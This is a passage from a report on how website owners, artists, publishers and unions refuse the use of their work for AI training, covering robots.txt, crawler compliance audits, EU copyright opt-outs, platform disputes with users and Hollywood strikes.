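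The first line names the crawler, and the slash in the second covers the whole site. Owners have to know a crawler's name to refuse it, and one company may run several crawlers. OpenAI uses GPTBot for training, OAI-SearchBot for its search results and ChatGPT-User to open a page when somebody asks the chatbot about it. Owners can also refuse every crawler and list exceptions, but they may lose visitors if they forget a search engine.

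Robots.txt rules are requests. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) quotes the technical standard, under which the rules are not a form of access authorization. To block crawlers, many site owners rely on Cloudflare, a company that passes traffic between websites and their visitors. In December 2024 it launched a tool that turns robots.txt rules into firewall rules, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, so a refused crawler no longer receives the page. The firewall has to recognise the crawler first, but a crawler can give any name, including that of an ordinary web browser.

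Naming a crawler also doesn't specify which uses the owner allows. Two newer signals let owners do this. Cloudflare's Content Signals, introduced in 2025, let an owner add a line such as `Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no`, which permits search but refuses training. The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep), which French publishers developed, lets owners use a separate file or the page's code to reserve their rights against automated analysis. Owners can also charge for access through Cloudflare's "pay per crawl", in which the site sends a crawler a price instead of the page. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a similar system of machine-readable terms, argues that robots.txt records a preference and cannot serve as a licence.

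### Copies on other sites

All these methods apply the refusal to a website. A photographer's picture may appear on her own site, in an agency's catalogue, in a client's advertisement and in hundreds of reposts, but she controls only her own site. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) concludes that nobody can opt out every copy of a work or opt out of every AI system.

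A developer can also get a site's pages from somebody else, most obviously from Common Crawl's archive. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) calls robots.txt a leaky solution because it covers only direct scraping. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, examined 3.4 million websites in five European countries. Among those that refused AI crawlers by name, only 18% in Hungary and 53% in Poland also refused CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. CCBot could still copy the others, and a developer could then download their pages from the archive without visiting the sites.

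A developer can check each archived site's robots.txt file and delete the pages it blocks, as the Swiss developers of Apertus did. But copies republished elsewhere remain, as Fan and colleagues found with *New York Times* articles.

### How many sites refuse

In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) audited the websites behind three large collections of training text. In April 2023, hardly any of these sites restricted AI crawlers. A year later, restrictions covered more than 5% of all the text and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained domains. During that year, OpenAI announced GPTBot, a crawler that site owners could block by name.

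Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, traced the same rise through old copies of robots.txt files. Blocks on GPTBot rose after the announcement, while blocks on Google's search crawler stayed flat. Site owners were reacting to AI rather than becoming more hostile to crawlers in general.

Later counts range from under 1% to 60%, mainly because they cover very different websites.

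| When | Websites counted | Share refusing | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | The 2,000 largest sources in three training collections | 26.5%, at least one AI crawler | Longpre and colleagues |
| 2024 | Random sample from the same collections | 3.4%, at least one AI crawler | Longpre and colleagues |
| Late summer 2025 | The million most popular sites | 10.6%, GPTBot | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
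| Late summer 2025 | The thousand most popular sites | 25.2%, GPTBot | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| October 2026 | German sites known to Common Crawl | 0.70%, any AI training opt-out | Lawenda |
| October 2026 | Czech sites known to Common Crawl | 3.82%, any AI training opt-out | Lawenda |

In the five countries Lawenda studied, sites on a popularity ranking opted out between 3.6 and 13 times as often as other sites. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) found in *Is Misinformation More Open?* that 60.0% of reputable news sites completely refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. A developer who obeys every refusal therefore gets a somewhat less reliable selection of news.

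Most of the Czech Republic's 3.82% comes from one company, Shoptet, which hosts online shops. In late summer 2026 it began adding `search=yes, ai-train=no` to its customers' files unless they chose otherwise. That default produced 78% of all Czech opt-outs, and without it the rate would have been about 0.84%. When owners had to switch on a refusal themselves, as with Squarespace and Cloudflare's ready-made robots.txt, at most 2.1% did. The Czech figure is hard to call collective refusal, since many shop owners may not know they have refused anything.

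Lawenda's figures are also too low, because they start from Common Crawl's list of websites, which rarely includes sites that block Common Crawl. To measure the gap, he drew 10,000 domains at random from Slovakia's official register. In that sample, 4.30% of the working sites opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list. About a third of Slovak refusals were missing from the list.

### Do the crawlers obey?

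*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024), the most informative academic audit, recorded for six months which AI crawlers visited websites the researchers had set up and whether those crawlers followed robots.txt. Nine crawlers visited without being prompted.

| Company or organisation | Crawler | What it did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | Amazonbot | Obeyed |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Obeyed |
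| Apple | Applebot | Obeyed |
| Common Crawl | CCBot | Obeyed |
| Meta | Meta-ExternalAgent | Obeyed |
| OpenAI | GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot | Obeyed |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | Visited once without reading the file |
| ByteDance | Bytespider | Read the file and ignored it |

The researchers then asked AI assistants to open their pages. The assistants built into ChatGPT and Meta's products obeyed robots.txt, so ChatGPT-User behaved differently in this test than in the earlier one. Of 23 crawlers used by third-party assistants, only one read and obeyed the file, and 20 never requested it.

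In the audit, the training crawlers of most big American developers complied with sites' requests. The worst offenders were small services that fetch pages to answer users' questions, which pose a different threat because the pages they fetch may not end up in a training set. The audit covered only the researchers' own sites and could identify only crawlers that gave their real names. A company that also sent a second crawler disguised as a browser would still have passed the audit.

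Companies that sell protection against crawlers report worse behaviour. In August 2025 Cloudflare said that Perplexity, an AI search company, had used undeclared crawlers and switched networks to reach sites that had refused its official crawler. TollBit, which charges AI companies for access to publishers' pages, put non-compliance among AI page fetchers in Europe at 15%, according to PPC Land. Both companies' reports carry some weight because they see far more traffic than a university can. But they profit when publishers are alarmed, and both reports concern services that look things up for users more than crawlers that gather training data.

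Google's compliance is harder to check because server logs cannot show it. Site owners can refuse training by naming "Google-Extended" in robots.txt, and 8.9% of the million most popular sites did so in 2025. But no separate crawler has that name, so Google's ordinary crawlers still copy the pages, and Google then has to keep them out of training internally.

Even for the other companies, logs show only that a crawler stayed away, not whether the company had copied the pages before the refusal or obtained them from somebody else. The audit by Liu and colleagues is therefore good evidence that refusals changed crawling, but not that refused work stayed out of the models.

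### What counts as a valid opt-out in Europe

In the European Union, a refusal can have legal force. The 2019 copyright directive contains two text and data mining exceptions, which let others copy works for automated analysis without permission. Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, and rightholders cannot opt out of it (*Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering*, 2025). Article 4 covers everyone else, including companies, but only if they have lawful access and the rightholder has not "expressly reserved" the use. For online material, the directive gives machine-readable form as an example of a suitable way to reserve the use.

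The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to identify and comply with these reservations. *Who Owns the Output?* (2025) notes that this applies to anyone who puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the training took place. Refusal did not produce this opt-out, since Article 4 is older than GPTBot and the wave of blocking that followed.

The directive does not specify which signals count. Germany accepts only a machine-readable reservation, Poland requires machine-readable form together with metadata, and Slovakia's law mentions no particular form. A reservation written as a sentence on a website might therefore be valid in Slovakia but not in Germany.

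The best-known dispute over this involves LAION, a German non-profit that built a free dataset of 5.85 billion pairs of images and captions. The stock photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION over one of his pictures, which it had found on an agency's website. The agency's terms barred automated programs, but in ordinary language. In September 2024 the Regional Court of Hamburg decided for LAION under the research exception to copyright. It added, in a non-binding remark, that a statement in ordinary language might be machine-readable, presumably because modern software can understand one. In December 2025 the appeal court called that question disputed and described the machine-readability requirement as open to any technology.

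The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, will rule in the photographer's case on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). A broad ruling in the photographer's favour could make existing terms of use count as refusals, but Lawenda estimates that fewer than 0.1% of sites in each of the five countries he studied have opt-outs in their terms.

Two other courts looked at robots.txt. The Budapest Court of Appeal accepted it as a machine-readable objection in a case about a search engine. The District Court of Amsterdam was stricter in October 2024, in a case that the publisher DPG Media and others brought against HowardsHome, a news monitoring service. It found the publishers' robots.txt insufficient because it refused only certain AI crawlers. That reasoning would affect many sites, since between 20% and 42% of the sites in Lawenda's study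 that refuse crawlers by name list only those of a single operator. To be safe, an owner would have to refuse every crawler that might mine the site, including ones the owner has never heard of.

The directive expects the rightholder to make the reservation. The Hamburg appeal court counted the agency's reservation as the photographer's own because the agency acted under a contract with him. It is an open question whether that reasoning also covers a shop platform that refuses crawlers by default on behalf of thousands of customers.

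#### The opinion on AI training

The question underlying all these cases is whether Article 4 covers AI training at all. The question reached the EU's Court of Justice when Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. Szpunar (2026) advised the judges on 3 November in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*. Such opinions do not bind the court, though it often follows them.

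Szpunar thought the court should not answer the questions about training, partly because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles. According to the summary in *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026), he still gave his view that Article 4 usually permits training on protected works, but that developers may not use obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites. If the court agrees, most developers in Europe will not need a licence unless the rightholder has opted out, and the form of the opt-out will matter a great deal.

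The first part of his advice matters just as much to refusers. A publisher that suspects a developer of ignoring its opt-out would face the same difficulty as Like Company, because it cannot see the training set, and the AI Act's public summaries do not list the specific websites.

Data protection law may give robots.txt some weight too. In summer 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national privacy regulators, published guidelines on scraping for generative AI. In *Why Europe’s new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark*, Zyte objects that the guidelines turn a crude 30-year-old web standard into a legal barrier. Zyte sells scraping services, so its complaint suggests the guidelines could have some effect.

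### The argument over a common standard

Developers that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice promise to follow robots.txt and any other widely adopted methods that an EU-level discussion has "generally agreed". To draw up a list, the European Commission ran a consultation from December 2025 to January 2026 and looked at seven methods. Participants disagreed at a workshop in June, the Commission delayed the second workshop, and it had published no list by October.

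The technology industry set out its objections in *Copyright & AI*, by de Champris (2026), on a site run by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies. He complains that the Commission shut such groups out of the workshops. He also calls two of the methods unworkable, TDMRep and a protocol from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) that attaches the creator's wishes to the individual file. He argues that people can alter such labels, that websites routinely strip them out, and that a label does not prove who owns the work. He also thinks separate opt-out systems would raise costs, so he wants international standards bodies to improve robots.txt instead.

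De Champris is right that labels get lost. TDMRep has also not been widely adopted, and was the main method in at most 1.73% of the opt-outs Lawenda found in any country. But a label inside an image file may stay with the picture when it is copied to another website, which robots.txt cannot do. If the Commission took the industry's advice, developers would keep the signal that is easiest for them to read, and photographers would be no better off. A more useful response to lost labels would be to require websites to preserve them, an option missing from his argument.

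Creative Commons, the organisation behind the free licences that many authors and universities use, published *Key Issues* (2026), a list of points for another Commission consultation on copyright. It complains that no agreed standard exists and that developers do not respect robots.txt. It proposes an EU standard and a central registry of opt-outs, and also wants a broader research exception and protection for public-interest uses of open material.

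Blocking crawlers does shut out researchers. *terms.txt* recounts a warning from Longpre and colleagues that owners who want to block commercial developers also block archives and academics, because robots.txt has no good way to tell them apart. CCBot gathers pages for both researchers and AI companies, and Lawenda could see the gap that blocking it left in his own data. Content Signals would reduce this damage by letting owners refuse training while allowing other uses. But owners would still have to rely on companies to be honest about how they use the copies.

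### When search and AI come from the same company

A site can block GPTBot and stay in Google's search results. Blocking Google's search crawler is much riskier, because a publisher that does so disappears from ordinary search as well as from the AI features the crawler supplies. These are AI Overviews, which appear above the links, and AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. This explains why blocking of Google's crawler stayed flat while blocking of GPTBot rose. Google-Extended doesn't solve the problem, because it has no effect on the AI features in search.

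In June 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of its AI answers without leaving search, according to World IP Review's *Google must give publishers opt-out choice from AI-driven search results*. In this report's terms, the order is a binding rule that requires a concession.

Publishers were not rushing to use it. In *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*, Tobitt (2026) described an industry event at the end of June where speakers urged publishers to experiment. One of them, Eugene Huang, called the decision "pretty historic", though he works for Prorata, which sponsored the panel and sells AI services to publishers. Google was still testing the new control and had reportedly threatened to exclude from its pilot AI deals any publishers who opted out.

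Even without that threat, a publisher has good reason to hesitate. If one newspaper withdraws its report of a court case, Google can summarise another paper's report and link to that paper instead. The paper that opted out loses visibility, and Google's answer is hardly worse. Opting out would hurt Google only if many publishers did it together, and each would rather others went first.

Refusing other companies may also reduce a publisher's traffic. PPC Land cites research from Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School that found news publishers who blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. The decline appeared in records of people's browsing, so it was not just a drop in visits from bots.

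Szpunar's opinion would strengthen publishers in one respect. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he thinks a chatbot that retrieves and reuses press articles in real time can infringe publishers' rights in certain circumstances. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, doubts how much this would help. He counts 34 assumptions about the market in the opinion, 18 of them unsourced. The central assumption is that publishers can bargain with Google, and no competition authority has found that they can.

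### Has blocking led to licences?

Some publishers combine blocking with licensing. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found news sites that refused all the popular AI crawlers except one, whose owner had a licensing agreement with them. A block makes such a deal more valuable, because the partner gets content its rivals cannot simply fetch.

This does not show that the block led to the deal, since a publisher may sign with one company and then refuse the others. Some licences came first. The Associated Press announced its agreement with OpenAI in July 2023, a few weeks before OpenAI published GPTBot's name and instructions for refusing it. OpenAI also pays for display rights and non-public archives, which a robots.txt rule does not control. Under Google's reported threat, refusing would lose a publisher a licence rather than help it get one.

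Better evidence would be a case in which a developer ignored a publisher's refusal, lost access to its new pages and then paid to get it back. Pay per crawl could eventually supply such a case, because it would record the price and the payment. According to *terms.txt*, GPTBot is the AI crawler that sites most often refuse by name and also the one they most often explicitly allow. Some owners evidently think being in ChatGPT is worth more than any payment they could get by refusing the crawler.

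The strongest blocks come from platforms that control access to a lot of original work. *Patreon Aims To Block Training Agents' Via Creators' Work* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Patreon, where fans pay artists, podcasters and writers, joined with Cloudflare to stop crawlers from using those creators' work for AI training. This arrangement has several advantages over a lone artist's robots.txt. Cloudflare can enforce it in the network, it covers creators who have never heard of GPTBot, and posts open only to paying members are less likely to have been copied across the web.

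It also leaves the decision to Patreon. If a developer offers to pay for access, it will negotiate with Patreon, much as Google negotiated with Reddit over posts that Reddit's users had written. Whether creators would have a say or get a share would depend on Patreon's terms.

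## What do platforms do when users object to AI training?

Patreon can refuse crawlers for all its creators at once because it runs the site that holds their work. A platform can also use this control against its users by training a model on their posts, licensing the posts to another company or restoring posts that users have deleted. Users have protested repeatedly since 2022. Most companies responded within weeks, and several changed a setting or some wording, but few stopped anything they were already doing.

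| Platform | Trigger | How users refused | Company's answer | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeviantArt, 2022 | Works open to AI datasets by default | Angry posts, threats to leave | Reversed the default in about a day | Concession |
| ArtStation, 2022 | AI images beside artists' portfolios | Filled the front page with protest images | Added an optional "NoAI" tag within about a week | Concession |
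| Reddit, 2023 | Charges for access to its data | Closed over 8,000 communities | Pressed moderators to reopen within days | None |
| Stack Overflow, 2024 | Deal with OpenAI | Deleted or overwrote answers | Restored them within days | None |
| Adobe, 2024 | Broad new terms | Threatened to cancel | Promised in its terms not to train on customers' work, in about two weeks | Binding rule, but one Adobe can rewrite |
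| WeTransfer, 2025 | Clause on machine learning | Threatened to leave | Removed the clause within days | New wording only |
| Twitch, 2026 | AI training by default | Petitioned for opt-in | Added an opt-out after about three months | Concession |

### Two art sites

DeviantArt, where people post their artwork, launched an image generator called DreamUp in November 2022. It ran on Stable Diffusion, a model that other organisations had already trained on images from across the web, including many from DeviantArt. The site also introduced a "noai" tag, a line in a page's code used to ask outsiders not to include the work in AI datasets. At first, artists had to add the tag themselves. After about a day of protest, DeviantArt applied it to every work unless the artist opted out.

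Outsiders could verify the new default by reading the code of any page. But the tag, like robots.txt, is only a request, so scrapers could ignore it. Artists could now object to the use of their work in future datasets, but DeviantArt kept offering DreamUp, which used a model trained on their old pictures.

ArtStation, a portfolio site popular with game and film artists, had no image generator of its own. In December 2022, its users objected to AI pictures appearing among theirs and filled the front page with the same "No to AI" image. ArtStation then let artists mark projects "NoAI" and banned AI developers from training on them. It did not extend the ban to unmarked projects, saying it did not want to become a gatekeeper that stifled AI research. It also hid some of the protest images.

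The protest at ArtStation was more visible, but DeviantArt conceded more to its users. It may have had more reason to do so because it was trying to sell an AI product to the people who were complaining.

### New practice or new wording?

In June 2024 Adobe, which makes Photoshop, asked customers to accept terms that let it access their work by automated and manual means. Some reported that they couldn't open their programs until they agreed. Many suspected that Adobe would train its image generator, Firefly, on their unfinished work, including confidential work for clients. Adobe replied that it had never done this. On 18 June it published terms promising not to train generative AI on customers' work unless they had submitted it to Adobe Stock, its picture marketplace.

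By Adobe's account, its practice did not change, but customers gained a contractual promise, which is stronger than a press statement because they can sue over it. The contributors whose pictures had trained Firefly gained nothing from the protest. Adobe paid them a bonus but gave them no way to opt out. Threats to cancel were also harder to carry out than they sounded. On 17 June the US government sued Adobe, alleging that it had hidden a large fee for ending an annual plan early.

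In July 2025, the file-transfer service WeTransfer published terms that would have let it use customers' files to improve machine learning models for content moderation. It deleted the reference to machine learning within days of the first complaints. The company said it did not train AI on customers' files and that the clause had covered a possible future tool for finding harmful content. If so, the protest may have stopped a use before it began. But the new clause still let WeTransfer use files for "operating, developing, and improving" its service, so customers depended mostly on its public assurance about AI training.

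Amazon was probably already training AI models on Twitch, its live-streaming service, when users objected. An executive, Mike Minton, said in 2024 that Amazon "for sure" used Twitch to train AI models, according to TechSpot's *Twitch finally gives streamers an AI training opt-out* (2026). In May 2026 users started a petition asking Twitch to leave training off unless they agreed to it. On 12 August Twitch added a switch that lets users turn training off, which its head of community presented as a response to users' wishes.

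The switch set off more anger than the petition had. Asked why training was on by default, Minton answered, "If it was opt in, nobody would opt in." He was conceding the users' main point, that Amazon depended on people who had not agreed. Users told one another where to find the switch, at the bottom of the "Security and Privacy" page (Velasco 2026, *Twitch Sparks Backlash For Enrolling Streamers In Amazon AI Training*). Twitch had not changed the default when these reports appeared.

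Streamers who used the switch gained some new protection, provided Amazon honours it, but it does not cover everything they say on Twitch. Users pointed out in a note attached to the announcement on X that when someone chats on another person's channel, the channel owner's setting applies.

### Why Reddit and Stack Overflow could overrule their users

On 12 June 2023, volunteer moderators closed more than 8,000 Reddit communities to the public to protest new charges for outside programs that read Reddit's data. The charges were about to put popular apps out of business. The developer of one app, Apollo, calculated that he would owe about $20 million a year. AI was part of Reddit's reason for the charges. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, had said in April that the company should not give its valuable data to the world's largest companies for free.

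The moderators could hide the posts but not remove them from Reddit's servers, and Reddit could take away their powers. When many communities stayed closed after the planned two days, Reddit told moderators that it would replace those who refused to reopen if others were willing to take over. Most communities reopened, Apollo shut down, and the charges took effect in July. Seven months later Reddit announced its licensing deal with Google. In September 2024 it began requiring moderators to get its approval before making a public community private, as they had done in the protest.

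Most participants in the blackout wanted to save their apps, so it was not mainly a protest against AI training. But it showed that the platform controlled the data. If the moderators had been trying to keep posts from AI developers, they would have failed in the same way.

Stack Overflow is a site where programmers answer one another's questions. In May 2024 it announced a partnership with OpenAI, and some contributors tried to delete their best answers or replace them with protest messages. Moderators restored the text and suspended some of the accounts for a week.

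Several rules had already made such a deletion strike almost impossible. Authors cannot delete an answer on their own once the person who asked has accepted it, and Stack Overflow keeps deleted posts on its servers, where experienced users can still read them. Contributors also publish under a Creative Commons licence that they cannot revoke. For years the site had released copies of all its posts for anyone to download, so copies would have survived even a successful deletion. A user can ask the site to remove their name from an answer, but the text, which is what a developer wants, stays.

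Stack Overflow had a reasonable argument for restoring the posts. Other programmers relied on them and would have suffered from the deletions long before OpenAI did. The contributors had also agreed to share their work with everyone. Many objected that OpenAI would use it without the credit the licence requires, but deleting the answers did not settle that question.

### Meta's European plans

People had more success against Meta in Europe, where they could turn to regulators. In May 2024 Meta told Europeans that from 26 June it would train AI on their public posts and photos. It relied on "legitimate interests", a legal ground that lets a company use personal data without consent if its reasons outweigh people's rights. Users could object through a form, but had to explain why.

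On 6 June noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, filed complaints in 11 countries. Eight days later Meta paused its AI training plan at the request of the Irish Data Protection Commission, its lead regulator in the EU. The dates support noyb's claim that it helped cause the pause, though regulators had been discussing the plan with Meta since March and the British ICO had also asked for a delay. The number of users who objected probably mattered little, because a regulator has to deal with a valid complaint even if only one person makes it.

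Meta resumed its AI training plans in the United Kingdom after three months and in the EU after more than eleven. Between the two restarts, the European Data Protection Board advised that legitimate interests could justify training an AI model in some circumstances. For the EU restart on 27 May 2025, Meta simplified the objection form, stopped requiring a reason and promised to honour the objections it had received in 2024. It limited training to adults' public posts and comments and what they typed to its chatbot. The Irish regulator welcomed the improvements.

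A German consumer organisation tried to stop the restart, but the Higher Regional Court of Cologne rejected its application on 23 May. The judges thought Meta had a legitimate aim and no equally effective, less intrusive way to achieve it. They gave weight to users' ability to object or make their posts private. The easier objection form that the earlier protests had won therefore helped Meta defend the training in court.

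In August 2025 a court in Schleswig-Holstein rejected a Dutch foundation's application because the foundation had waited too long to claim urgency. Both cases were urgent proceedings, in which judges make only a provisional assessment, so neither finally settled whether the training was lawful.

The right to object also has a gap much like the one at Twitch. Meta says that even after someone objects, it may still use pictures of them or comments about them that other users have posted publicly. Someone who has never had an account can be in the training data through a friend's public holiday photos.

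In October 2026, users in the EU and the UK could still object to AI training "for now", according to *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause* (Cole, 2026). In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a law that would state that legitimate interests can cover AI training and give people an unconditional right to object. This would strengthen Europeans' right to opt out but make it much harder for them to win an opt-in rule.

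### The same company in other countries

On 2 July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' personal data and set a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for each day of delay. It objected to Meta's legal basis for using the data, its poor explanation to users and the risk to children. Two weeks later Meta withdrew some of its AI features from Brazil, which put pressure on the regulator.

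On 30 August, Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, lifted its two-month ban on Meta using personal data to train AI, after Meta agreed to notify users, simplify its objection form and leave out under-18s' data for the time being. Brazilians got roughly what Europeans had, an opt-out that was easier to find than before.

More than 130,000 people reshared an Instagram message refusing Meta permission to train on their data, according to Popular Science's *Angry Instagram posts won't stop Meta AI from using your content*. The message had no effect because users had already granted permission by accepting Meta's terms. In September 2024, a Meta executive told an Australian Senate inquiry that the company had trained AI on adults' public posts going back to 2007. Australians could not opt out, while Europeans could, a difference she attributed to European laws.

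Comparing Meta's response across countries comes close to showing what caused it to pause AI training. Meta ran the same services and wanted the same kind of data everywhere, but it paused where a privacy regulator could stop it. Protest may have made the regulators act sooner, but protest produced nothing similar where no regulator could step in.

### The plan to copy business users' websites

Meta's next large dispute began on 15 October 2026, when the journalism site Nieman Lab reported on new terms for business accounts. The terms would have let Meta copy the websites connected to those accounts and use the contents to develop and train its products. ABC News' *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (2026) reported that they would have applied to every business client, without payment. A newspaper that had blocked Meta's crawler could have given permission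 by keeping a Facebook page.

Meta said it only wanted accurate information about products for sale and had no plan to scrape news sites. Its critics replied that the text allowed much more. The Association of American Publishers argued that by demanding permission, Meta was implicitly admitting that it needed permission.

Tameez (2026), in *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service*, gives the dates of the retreat.

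| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 16 October | Meta removes the word "train" and limits use to "advertising and business products" |
| 23 October | Meta moves the start from 30 October to 20 November |
| 28 October | Meta promises to consult publishers first |
| 5 November | Meta postpones the terms indefinitely |

The first step changed only the wording, and lawyers warned that the terms still gave Meta broad rights to copy websites. The later steps stopped the terms from taking effect. By then, a Norwegian court had suspended the terms on 28 October at the request of 180 media companies, and a Brazilian court had also issued an injunction. On 30 October the CMA had opened an investigation into whether Meta was abusing a dominant position. Two US senators, one from each party, had asked Meta to withdraw the plan.

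On 22 October, Megan Wimberley, the founder of Cowgirl Artists of America, called for a "Meta blackout" in which artists would post nothing from 30 October to 6 November. InternetUA's *Художники йдуть із Facebook та Instagram через використання їхніх робіт* (2026) credits pressure from the creative community with the delays. Some of that pressure may have helped, but the first delay came a day after Wimberley's call and a week before the blackout began. Hutchinson's *Meta delays business terms update over data scraping concerns* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta was waiting while European and British regulators sought clarity. Meta's statement on 28 October mentioned feedback from publishers. Publishers and regulators therefore probably had more influence than the blackout.

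The postponement did not satisfy the Norwegian publishers, who wanted Meta to respect refusals of scraping, pay for any journalism it used in AI products under separate voluntary agreements, and not penalise publishers who declined the new terms. Meta had agreed to none of this when it shelved the plan. Its existing terms, which already let it train on ordinary users' public posts, stayed in force.

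### What it costs to leave

Some artists left anyway. Slashdot's *Artists Are Quitting Facebook and Instagram* (2026) quotes a CNN report from late November, three weeks after the postponement, in which Wimberley said she was deleting all her Meta accounts. She had come to see the platforms as a source of free material for AI. An official of the Guild of Artists and Artisans said many artists in the United States had begun removing their accounts. CNN interviewed more than a dozen artists, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Artists are quitting Instagram and Facebook* (2026), but gave no count of departures, and a few thousand would not be noticeable in Meta's user figures.

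Samantha Waldron, who runs a photography studio in Wisconsin, only partly left Meta's platforms. She deleted the studio's Facebook pages, turned its Instagram business account into a personal one, and removed most of the posts and all links to outside sites, according to a Chinese retelling of the CNN report, 凤凰网's *AI仿作播放5000万次，Meta条款风波下艺术家用删除账号投票* (2026). These changes targeted the proposed terms, which covered business accounts and linked websites. They did less to limit Meta's existing use of data, since any public posts on the personal account remained available for training.

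Many artists who leave Instagram lose customers, because buyers find them there and followers do not move automatically to Patreon or Substack. *Artist starts legal case against Meta for deleting her Instagram account* (Dawson, 2026) reports that the artist Emma Shapiro's case lists the loss of her archive, audience, professional visibility and a place for public debate. Meta had deleted her account, so she was not protesting, but an artist who quits by choice loses much the same things, although she can save copies of her pictures first.

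When users leave a platform in protest, the alternative has to be ready for them. In June 2024, artists angry at Meta moved to Cara, a portfolio site that bans AI images. Cara grew from about 40,000 users to 650,000 in roughly a week, and its founder got a hosting bill of about $96,000. Business Insider's *Artists are terrified Instagram is stealing their work* (2024) called Cara an imperfect solution even at the height of the rush. Artists need buyers more than they need other artists, and most buyers stayed on Instagram.

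Leaving also does little about imitation, which was the most immediate complaint. Matty Burnham, a British watercolour painter, found a seller making AI versions of his pictures and offering them through fake profiles. Andrew Scott, an artist in New York, wrote to an imitator whose AI video based on his work had 50 million views. The imitator admitted copying him, unfollowed him and carried on. Opting out of training would not have stopped either imitator, because anyone can feed a picture into a generator and ask for a variation, even if the model was not trained on that picture. If Burnham or Scott deleted his account, his own work would disappear from the platform but the fakes would remain.

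### Do opt-outs reach back to past data?

None of the companies in these disputes announced that it had removed users' past data from a trained model. An opt-out can usually only keep old posts out of the next training set. LinkedIn, which began training on members' posts before many had noticed, stated in 2024 that opting out did not affect training that had already taken place.

When asked whether Amazon had already trained on Twitch users' streams, Minton said he did not know what it had used. His remark in 2024 makes it likely that Amazon had used some streams, but he did not name a model, so a streamer who opted out in August 2026 could not tell whether Amazon had already used theirs.

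The main benefit of Meta's pause was that Europeans had almost a year to object before the company trained on their posts, so an objection could cover everything they had ever posted. People who objected after 27 May 2025 could affect only later training. Meta had also released many of its models for anyone to download, and it could not have recalled those copies if a court had later ruled against it.

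Regulators have gone further than platforms. In August 2024 the Irish regulator took X, Elon Musk's social network, to court for using posts to train its chatbot, Grok. X agreed to stop using Europeans' posts that it had collected between 7 May and 1 August, and in September it made the commitment permanent. The regulator did not announce that X had deleted or retrained any version of Grok already trained on those posts.

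European regulators may have the power to order a company to erase unlawfully used data or, if necessary, the model itself, according to a December 2024 statement by the European Data Protection Board. The US Federal Trade Commission had already issued such an order in a 2021 facial recognition case. Complying is expensive because nobody can reliably remove one person's posts from a large model without retraining it. A company has little reason to do that for users who cannot take their old posts with them when they leave.

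## What have strikes won on training data?

A strike stops a studio from finishing its films until it settles, whereas an artist who deletes her Instagram account in protest acts alone and loses her audience. Strikes between 2023 and 2025 won American writers and performers enforceable rules on AI-written scripts and digital copies of actors, but almost nothing on the use of old scripts and films as training data. Hollywood studios accepted their first obligations on training data in 2026, without a strike. They must now tell the unions about certain training licences, but the unions cannot veto them.

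### What a union adds to refusal

US labour law obliges an employer to negotiate in good faith with the union that represents its workers, but AI developers have no such duty to users who protest. The law also protects the right to strike, although employers may hire replacements. Once the two sides settle, the contract binds every company that signed it, and the union can take a breach to an arbitrator, who can award damages.

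Self-employed creators have less protection. If American novelists agreed not to license their books below a certain price, they could face a price-fixing case. Employees who bargain through a union are exempt from the ban on price-fixing.

A strike withholds new work, so it differs from the data strikes that researchers have simulated. During the 2023 strikes, the studios kept the scripts and films they already owned. The unions' leverage came from idle productions and didn't depend on whether an AI developer could find other training data.

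The law also limits what a union can insist on. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA explained in its *Instagram Live Q & A on AI* that employers must bargain over wages, hours and working conditions, but other subjects are discussed only if both sides agree. The union thought AI involved both kinds of subject and that the line between them was unclear. Putting an actor's digital double in a new film plainly affects her wages. A studio could more easily argue that selling a 1990s film to an AI developer is a business decision it need not bargain over.

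### The writers' strike of 2023

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union for film and television writers, went on strike on 2 May 2023. The day before, it had set out both sides' positions in a table (WGA, 2023). The guild wanted to stop studios from using AI to write or rewrite scripts, treating AI text as source material, or training AI on its members' work. The Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios, rejected these demands and offered an annual meeting about new technology. Most of the other demands were about pay and staffing.

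In AMPTP's *Read the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producer Positions* (2023), the studios said that writers wanted to use AI themselves without changing how credits are decided, which was complicated because AI material can't be copyrighted. They also pointed out that the existing contract already defined a writer as a person, and said that AI needed "a lot more discussion".

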